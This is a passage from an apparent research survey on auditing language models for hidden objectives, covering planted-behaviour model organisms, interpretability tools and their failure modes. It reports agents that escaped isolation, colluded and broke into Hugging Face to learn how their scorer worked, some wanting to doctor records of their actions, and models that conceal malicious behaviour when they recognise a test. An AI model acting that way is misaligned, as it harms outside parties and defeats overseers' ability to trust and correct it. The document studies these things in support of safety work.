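| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

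When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked better than any tool. Otherwise the best methods were gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if each fact changed slightly, and relevance patching, a refinement of the same idea. They gained about 3 to 5 points, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Tools that read out what the model represents did no better than having no tool. Zhong and colleagues attributed this to the tools' scores depending more on which fact was being scored than on whether that fact was part of the rule. For one such tool, the first factor explained 47% of the variation in scores and the second explained 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%.

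This is the same difference between decodable information and information in use, measured on models where the right answer is known. The gradient results are encouraging because they depend on what information the model uses. However, each planted rule is a checklist of one to four facts, which is a set of habits by the standards of the previous sections, so *Pando* doesn't test whether any tool could find a search or the criterion behind it.

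### Model organisms that training has damaged

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that planting a behaviour can damage a model, and that tests on damaged models may give misleading results. They say a model organism should keep its general abilities, and its answers and activations should look like the original model's. According to them, *AuditBench*, the *Lottery* and the first audit all reported how often the model showed the planted behaviour, but none reported these other properties.

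In a check of 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned no explanation, the models' writing when asked to reason was easy to tell from the original model's, and their chat quality score was 85.7% of the original's. Some had been trained so narrowly on answering yes or no that they gave no reason when asked for one, which makes questioning look less useful than it would be on an ordinary model. Retraining on the same rules with DPO repaired much of the damage.

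The repaired models were also easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they make most likely. Changes in the models' general abilities and naturalness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens improved. Among 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Planted behaviours may therefore not always be too easy to read. Building the quirk into the original training tended to hide it, but damage from careless training can hide it too, at least from this tool.

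Wang, Bau and Wallace then trained 163 models with medical biases, such as choosing a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman or a lower dose when the patient is Asian. An automated auditor did best on models whose written reasoning openly mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Among the models biased by race, those with better medical knowledge showed more visible traces of the bias, while among those biased by gender, models with better chat quality showed fewer. These results are correlations, so a model's condition may not itself determine how well an audit goes. The researchers also found that moving the trained weights 20% of the way back to their original values left the planted bias about as strong and restored some of what training had damaged. This gives researchers an easy way to test whether an audit's success depends on the damage.

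### Finding an objective that nobody planted

Auditors of these models had advantages they would not have with an objective that arose in ordinary training. They knew there was something to find. In the first audit, a few hundred documents stated the reason for the model's behaviour, and finding them was nearly the whole task. *AuditBench* shows that such documents help, because models that had learned from written descriptions were the easiest to audit. An objective that reinforcement learning produces by strengthening whatever earned reward may have no written description in the training data, and Marks and colleagues expect audits of such models to be harder.

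An auditor would also have no clean original for comparison. The auditor could compare a finished model with an earlier stage of its training, but the two would differ in everything the model learned in between, and an unwanted objective would be one change among thousands. The *Lottery* reports that its tools did less well without a comparison model and points out that most frontier models have no natural one.

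For ordinary models, these audits mostly provide evidence about methods. Several of the tools can turn up a clue about a behaviour that a model conceals, and the features on the assistant's marker did so without anyone guessing the subject first. It's reasonable to expect the same tools to find some natural objectives, particularly ones that training data discusses at length, such as a language model's wish to score well. The success rates can't be transferred, because they fell from 51% to 22% between two ways of training the same behaviours into the same model, and nobody knows where an ordinary model would fall. Finding nothing would be even less informative, which limits what a clean audit can show.

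An auditor of an ordinary model would also have no one to confirm the answer. The teams in the first audit could check theirs by asking the model to list the biases, since it had read about all of them. Confessions are poor evidence elsewhere. In *AuditBench*, models steered toward honesty admitted to faults they did not have. Marks and colleagues used a better check on their own model before the audit began. An auditor who suspects that a model plays to its reward model can write an article that falsely attributes a preference to reward models, predict how the model will behave after reading it, and compare the result with its behavior when the article is about mathematicians. This works on any model, whether or not its training data mentions the objective, but the auditor must first suspect the objective, and the fourth team still did not after 70 hours.

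## Evidence about the goals of language models in use

When nobody has planted an objective in a model, an investigator has to look for evidence of its goals in its actions, its written reasoning, its activations and the choices it makes when asked. One unusually large body of written reasoning comes from a security incident.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

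Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote before acting, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading.

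ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible. They had found another way to work out the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The analysis agents labelled the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive, allowing several motives per agent.

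| Motive found in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the chance arose | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agents picked one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

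The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Either motive would explain the attack, but the written reasoning favours the scorer, because many agents were already confident that no solution existed and would have had little use for a stolen one.

The agents were also wrong about how they were scored. OpenAI was not checking transcripts, and METR believes an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the answer it already had. An observer who knew the real scoring rule but not the agents' belief might have had to invent a strange objective to explain the attack. The same problem arose with Bellot and colleagues' medical system.

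A simple aim of getting a high score does not explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information. A few reasoned that they had little to lose because they expected the scorer to reject them anyway. Others mentioned altruism or obedience to the group. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, so a habit of cooperation could explain part of this behavior.

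By contrast, one agent dropped an experiment of its own shortly before submitting. It estimated that the experiment could help its score in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil it in more than 20%. This looks a lot like search by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since the agent wrote down the options, estimated how well each served an aim, and chose accordingly. But this search is in the text, and the transcripts cannot show whether the comparison determined the choice or justified one the network had already made. They also do not show whether the network runs a search internally.

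METR's evidence therefore bears mainly on which objective the agents had, and only in this situation. There is some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning, because a search of the transcripts found no agent planning to doctor it to fool the scorer, although many wanted to doctor the record of their actions. METR suspects that this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning. But the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and they made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. METR also could not rule out that the analysis agents were lying, since GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident.

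METR could not run experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. A useful experiment would be to tell fresh copies truthfully that the scorer checks only the answer. Their interest in Hugging Face should disappear if they were after a high score, but not if they wanted access for its own sake. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the report criticised OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms.

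### Monitors of what a model does not write down

Anthropic has looked for similar evidence in activations and reports some of this work in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, it used interpretability tools to look for awareness of being tested, reasoning about a grader and negative emotions that the models had not put into words. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that such cases have no known right answer and that Anthropic hedges most of its examples.

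Anthropic's activation monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of Claude Opus 4.8's sampled training episodes. This figure measures how often a certain activation pattern was present. To conclude that the model was aware of its grader in those episodes, we would need to know the monitor's error rates. If it detects 80% of real cases and also flags 3% of the other episodes, the true share is about 2.6%, since 0.8 × 2.6% + 0.03 × 97.4% is about 5%. If it flags 5% of the others, the true share could be zero. Researchers would normally estimate these error rates from cases where they know the answer, but the model's output in these episodes didn't mention grading, so it can't be used to check the monitor.

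The steering experiment on Claude Fable 5 is stronger evidence because it showed that the model uses its representation of the grader. But awareness of a grader or a test is a belief about the situation, and by itself it is not evidence about whether the model contains an optimizer or what it pursues. An investigator still needs to know about this awareness to interpret the model's behavior in tests.

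### The Jacobian lens and the global workspace

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a more general way of reading unspoken content. It draws on global workspace theory, which was developed to explain why people have access to only some of what their brains do. In the paper's example, the brain adjusts our posture without our noticing, but we can describe an image that comes to mind and reason about it. According to the theory, information becomes accessible when the brain places it in a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read.

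Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with the same functions in language models, without taking a position on whether models have experiences. They started from the content a model is ready to put into words. For each layer *ℓ*, they computed

*J*ℓ = E[ ∂*h*final,t′ / ∂*h*ℓ,t ],

where *h*ℓ,t is the model's activations at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, and *h*final,t′ is its activations at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. The average covers a thousand prompts and all the pairs of tokens within them. To read an activation *h*, they calculate

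lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ℓ*h*)),

where norm rescales the numbers, *W* turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens. The older logit lens leaves out *J*ℓ, so it works poorly in early layers, which represent things differently from the last one.

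The averaging separates words a model tends to produce in general from words it produces only in a particular context. Suppose a pattern of activations raises the score of "reward" by 0.5 in every prompt. The average is 0.5, and the word appears in the lens's output. If the pattern instead raises the score by 3 in one prompt out of a thousand and has no effect in the others, the average is 0.003, and the word will probably not appear. The lens could therefore miss a goal that a model can express only in rare circumstances.

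When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted. The lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The words were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and predictions of the next token in the last few. When the researchers suppressed this content, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace, so the model can do a lot without it.

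Some of the words bear on motives. In tests of misbehaviour, the lens showed "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's answers did not mention them. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as recognition of a test. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. If removing unrelated words of similar strength has no such effect, this suggests that a model's good behaviour in a test can depend on knowing that it is being tested.

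A training experiment provides further evidence that the workspace affects behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace, and removing them largely reversed the improvement.

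None of this shows that the model contains an optimizer. A model that searched by comparing plans might well hold them in the workspace, but a list of words does not show several options or a score for each. The lens is more useful for suggesting what an objective might be. In a model trained to please reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias", which would have given an auditor a good lead. But a model may have "reward" in its workspace because it wants reward, knows something about reward, or is trying to ignore it. Apart from some extensions, the lens covers only concepts that a single token can name, and it cannot detect a preference that is built into the weights and never takes the form of a word. When Szablewski and colleagues tried it on models with planted quirks, its success depended heavily on how they had trained the quirk in.

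### Utility functions fitted to a model's choices

Another approach is to ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of outcomes described in text and made them choose one from each pair. They then fitted a random utility model, in which each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*x and a variance *σ*x², and

P(*x* chosen over *y*) = Φ((*μ*x − *μ*y) / √(*σ*x² + *σ*y²)),

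where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that a model will choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If the first two rates held but the model chose the first over the third only 60% of the time, no utilities of this kind would fit all its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities of this kind fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Linear probes could also predict the fitted utilities from activations, more accurately in larger models. They concluded that language models develop value systems as they grow.

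The method has weaknesses. A model that has to choose will give an answer even if it is indifferent, so a small effect of wording can look like a preference. Karvonen and colleagues mention that small changes to a prompt can change the name of a story's main character for no apparent reason. A model may also act differently from the preferences it states.

A good fit is evidence about what a model prefers, at least when asked, but only weak evidence about what it pursues. A set of scores could also predict the preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents, though no one showed that the agents used such scores. The probes show that the activations contain information related to the utilities, but the same would be true of a model that had learned how people rank outcomes. Lowering the represented utility of one outcome, as in a devaluation test, could show whether the model acts on that utility.

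### Explanations that predict what would change a model's behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues test explanations of behaviour that nobody deliberately introduced. Their pipeline, CHIVE, gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Another AI judges how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

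In one investigation, Google's model Gemma-3-27B often gave the wrong output range for a short function. The call randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 answers gave the range as 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers, which suggests that Gemma had relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

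In another case, which looked more like evidence of a bad objective, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight. The pipeline traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An observer who saw only the original conversation might have thought the model was hostile to oversight.

The researchers then tested whether looking inside a model helps to predict the results of such experiments. They turned the edits into claims that a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. An AI predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times: a sparse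 autoencoder, activation oracles, or natural-language autoencoders. The last two describe activations in words.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models the researchers studied. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings. The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Natural-language autoencoders produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

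This helps explain why the same kinds of tools did better on planted behaviours. A concept such as reward model bias stands out when a model is writing an omelette recipe. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is usually something already in the prompt, so the investigator learns little from finding it among the active features. The experiment does not test methods such as steering, because Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors only read activations. They reasoned that intervening would be close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess.

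Most of CHIVE's explanations identify what in a prompt triggers one behaviour, not an objective, and CHIVE provides no evidence about whether a model contains an optimizer. The same procedure could test an objective if investigators edited the outcomes available to a model instead of the wording of the prompt. For the Hugging Face agents, that would mean changing what they believed about the scorer.

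The pipeline's results also give a reason for caution about written reasoning, the main evidence on those agents' motives. When Karvonen and colleagues ran it on reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the models' written reasoning, and some cases where that reasoning misrepresented the cause. They also trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so there was no sign that a model knows more about the causes of its behaviour than an outsider does. An agent's reasoning before it acts may be more informative than these predictions, because it can help produce the action. To find out whether it did, an investigator would have to change the reasoning and see whether the agent still did the same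 thing.

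## Why current tools cannot yet certify an inner optimizer

The strongest evidence that current methods offer comes from changing something inside a model and seeing its behaviour change. But investigators first have to choose what to change. When nobody knows what the objective might be, the candidates usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which misses some of what the model represents.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

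The features of a sparse autoencoder only approximate the activations, and the remainder, *h* − *Dz*, has no label. In the basic version, part of this remainder comes from the penalty that training puts on the coefficients. Suppose the activations contain a concept at strength *c*, and no other feature overlaps with it. If the penalty is λ for each unit of the coefficient, the autoencoder does best by choosing the *z* that minimises

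(*c* − *z*)² + λ*z*.

For a concept of strength *c*, the autoencoder's best coefficient is *z* = *c* − λ/2, or zero if *c* is smaller than λ/2, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. With λ = 0.6, a concept at strength 2 gets a coefficient of 1.7, and one at strength 0.25 gets zero. So the autoencoder understates strong concepts and drops weak ones, although a weak concept can matter a lot if later layers multiply it by large weights. Newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features, which avoids the understatement but still drops concepts that rank too low.

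Researchers can estimate how much an autoencoder misses by running the network on the autoencoder's approximation in place of its real activations. Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The part of the activations that the autoencoder missed therefore held a good part of what separates GPT-4 from a weaker model, and nobody can interpret that part.

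The sparse autoencoder tool that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their automated auditor covered only one layer of the model and 50 general prompts. It kept the 50 most active features at each token, and another model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. The output would therefore have missed an objective that was active in another layer, on other prompts, or through a mixture of features with no common theme. The tool helped the auditor little on any kind of model.

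Even a complete list of a network's features would not show that the network performs a search. As Barez and colleagues point out, feature analysis describes activations in isolation, while behaviour comes from many components interacting across layers. An investigator might find features for "cheese", "left path" and "right path" without learning whether any component compares the paths.

### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

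Activation patching can test a candidate. Investigators often patch a single direction instead of a whole layer. If *v* is a direction of length one, and *p*A and *p*B measure how far the activations in runs A and B extend along it, then the patched activations in run B are

*h*B + (*p*A − *p*B)*v*.

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the output as desired. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can create a variable the model did not already use.

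Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units. The units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries the signal. Suppose the network runs on an input of 1, and an investigator patches in activations from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the investigator had set the third unit to 5. The patch used a difference in the first unit, which normally has no effect, to activate the second, which is normally zero.

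Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model can finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone, where the right name is "Mary". The researchers looked for the place where the model represents which name came first. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% removes the preference and anything more reverses it. A learned direction scored 46.7% in a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to this task. Patching the whole block scored −8%, so it slightly helped the model. At least three quarters of the dimensions in such a block have no effect on its output, so activations can differ in many harmless ways. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, its score fell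 to 13.5%.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. By this approximation, the rest of the GPT-2 block must have contributed about −8 − 46.7 = −54.7%. Makelov and colleagues describe the same situation as two parts whose effects normally cancel.

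Excesses like this are common. On the CausalGym benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective, which rewards larger effects without limit. When they trained the same method to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They propose using the whole-state patch as a reference for any learned direction, which takes little compute because it involves no training.

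Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They took the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and applied the test of removing the part with no effect. With the same inputs of 1 and 5, the output dropped from 5 to 1.8, so the test would also reject the correct unit. They consider it an ordinary fact about geometry that a representation overlaps with directions that later layers ignore. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the learned directions in such blocks changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so three that each shifted the preference by half would together reliably change the answer.

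The reply seems right that this test cannot settle a case by itself. The comparison with the whole block is harder to dismiss, because a variable does not drive the model's choice if the rest of the block cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues also described a success. A learned direction in the main stream of activations that runs through the model scored 140.7%, and it still scored 127.5% after a similar removal. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), so the two sides may not have disagreed much.

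### Several explanations for one network

Suppose a tiny network outputs 1 when exactly one of two lights is on. It might compute "at least one is on" and "both are on", and output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Or it might compute "only the left is on" and "only the right is on", and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs. Reading the hidden units of a trained network often doesn't show which method it uses, because the intermediate steps of both can be decoded from them.

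Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on logical functions and small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for the finding that many algorithms can fit the same network. Larger networks have a related problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the set of components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour can change substantially when they reword the prompts or swap in equivalent examples.

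It may not matter which account of the lights is true. But suppose one account of a maze network includes a comparison of routes, and an equally good account includes only rules for turning. Which one is true then matters a great deal, because the network is an inner optimizer only under the first.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The investigator writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables and chooses an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the network's activations as new variables. They then swap one variable between two runs of the network, do the same in the algorithm, and check whether the outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree.

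Sutter and colleagues prove that this score is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because, given a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task. The main assumption is that the network's activations differ for every input, which seems close to true in practice. A complicated enough map can then, in effect, look up the input from its activations and rearrange them to give whatever output the algorithm calls for.

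They also trained such maps. For the task with Mary and John, they used an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names recur. The alignment was perfect even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not guarantee that a map works on inputs it was not fitted to, but the researchers scored their maps on held-out examples.

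Simpler maps were more informative. For a model with 410 million weights, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even at the start. One- and two-layer maps reached a perfect fit only later in training, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. A good fit with a simple map is therefore some evidence about what the model has learned. But relying only on simple maps assumes that networks store information simply, and researchers have found concepts that networks do not store linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and know of no principled way to choose how complex the map may be.

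*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this result to Hilary Putnam and John Searle's older argument that almost any physical object implements almost any program if we may pair their states however we like. The theorem suggests that requiring the right causal relations does not block this argument when the pairing is unrestricted, though many philosophers expected it would.

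Even linear maps can mislead researchers about which variables a model uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. A benchmark had suggested that the model might keep a variable for whether to carry a one, and they trained a nearly rotational linear map that seemed to find it. Swapping the variable from "18 + 11", which needs no carry, into "27 + 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps mostly worked. But when they removed the two dimensions the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated, but they argue that the map had joined two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from those without and another that raises or lowers the answer by ten. With the same method, they made the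 gender of a sentence's subject control whether another model chose a singular or a plural verb.

A false objective could arise in the same way. Suppose one direction in a maze network records the colour of the cheese without affecting anything, and another makes the mouse turn left. A learned map could combine the two, so that swapping the colour would seem to change the mouse's objective. Testing from many starting points would expose this error, but it would not expose a map that combined the colour with a real target variable. The mouse would then really search for the new target, and the investigator would correctly conclude that it searches but misidentify what normally sets its target.

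### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An investigator can show that a network contains an inner optimizer by finding one search mechanism that passes the tests, but to show that it contains none, they have to rule out search in every part of the network, on every input, and in forms nobody has thought of. Even in the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels.

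Objectives that are rarely triggered are harder to detect. If an objective affects one conversation in 10,000 and an auditor reads 1,000 conversations at random, there is about a 90% chance that none of them shows it. A model under pressure to look aligned may also have internals that mislead the tools.

How much should a clean audit reassure us? Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden objective, that an audit catches it 58% of the time, and that it raises a false alarm for 10% of the other models. Of 1,000 models, the audit would sort them like this:

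| | Audit reports an objective | Audit reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with a hidden objective | 58 | 42 |
| 900 models without one | 90 | 810 |

The audit clears 852 models, 42 of which have a hidden objective, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 5%. A positive result raises it only to 39%, because 90 of the 148 positive results are false.

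These rates are illustrative. The 58% is the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, but the 10% rates are invented. *AuditBench* could not measure false alarms because every model in it had a hidden behaviour. With the 22% success rate on the hardest kind of model, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden objective only to 8.8%. An audit would have to catch about 92% of hidden objectives to lower it to 1%.

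Repeating the audit helps if each attempt misses different things. A second, independent clean result would lower the 5% to 2.4%. But two audits with the same tools probably share blind spots, and if the second misses exactly what the first missed, it adds nothing. An audit for hidden objectives also cannot show that a network runs no search, because a search can serve an objective that isn't hidden.

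### Compact proofs

The nearest thing to a literal certificate is a compact proof, a mathematical guarantee about a network's performance that uses an explanation of how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a researcher writes a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy that must hold in the worst case. A good explanation gives a bound close to the true accuracy and makes the proof short, meaning the verifier needs little computation.

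Gross and colleagues developed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using one-layer, attention-only transformers that output the largest of several numbers. To see why an explanation shortens the proof, suppose the input has four numbers, each with 64 possible values. Checking every input means running the network on 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. If the explanation is that the network attends to the largest number and copies it, the verifier can look at tables of how strongly the network attends to each value and what it then copies. A table for every pair of values has only 4,096 entries. The verifier still has to work out the worst case across combinations of values, but this takes far less computation than running the network on all of them.

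Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that they could grade an explanation by the tightness of the bound. They also found a serious obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. Every explanation leaves small, patternless parts of the weights unexplained, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the worst direction at once. If there are 100 independent errors, each at most 0.1 in size, they will usually add up to no more than about 1 or 2, but in the worst case they add up to 10. If the right answer leads by a margin of 5, the network will almost never go wrong, yet the proof fails. What a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained in a large model would cause the same problem on a much larger scale.

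*Evaluating Explanations* lists two later studies that use compact proofs, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). Nobody seems to have produced such a proof for a language model in ordinary use. Gross et al. suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with guarantees about typical cases, which would scale better. But with an inner optimizer, the worry is mostly about atypical cases.

The proofs also don't guarantee what a certificate would need, because they bound accuracy on a stated set of inputs, and a network that searches and one that follows rules can both be accurate on those inputs. A proof about optimizers would need an exact definition of an optimizer, which the field still lacks.

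### What researchers expect interpretability to deliver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic about interpretability in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared its aim to an MRI scan for AI models and set his company the goal of using it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and is an author of the paper on dormant pathways, disagreed in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will be reliable enough to rule out deception in very capable systems, but that interpretability is worth having as one of several layers of defence.

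Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 could still be met, but on present evidence that looks unlikely. His company's tools have produced useful leads. They helped human auditors find a planted objective, and they now detect signs of grader awareness that a model has not written down. But in *AuditBench*, tools that examine a model's internals did worse than well-designed prompting, and the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not improve predictions of ordinary behaviour.

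The results so far fit Nanda's view better, including his doubts about behavioural tests, since the best prompting tool in *AuditBench* missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. They support it only indirectly, though, because his argument concerns systems more capable than the ones in these audits.

Wu and colleagues, who developed causal abstraction, wrote in their reply that if the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, the algorithm faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions performed. The random networks that scored 100% do not contradict this claim, since it covers only those interventions, but they show how little it implies about how the network runs without them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the similar point that exact agreement does not establish where in the network each variable is. *Parasite Features* treats agreement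 under intervention as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and recommends also looking at where the activations for ordinary inputs lie. In a genuine case of verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region of the activations that produces plural verbs before anyone intervened. An investigator could similarly check that a supposed target variable already holds "cheese" whenever an unedited mouse is on its way to the cheese.
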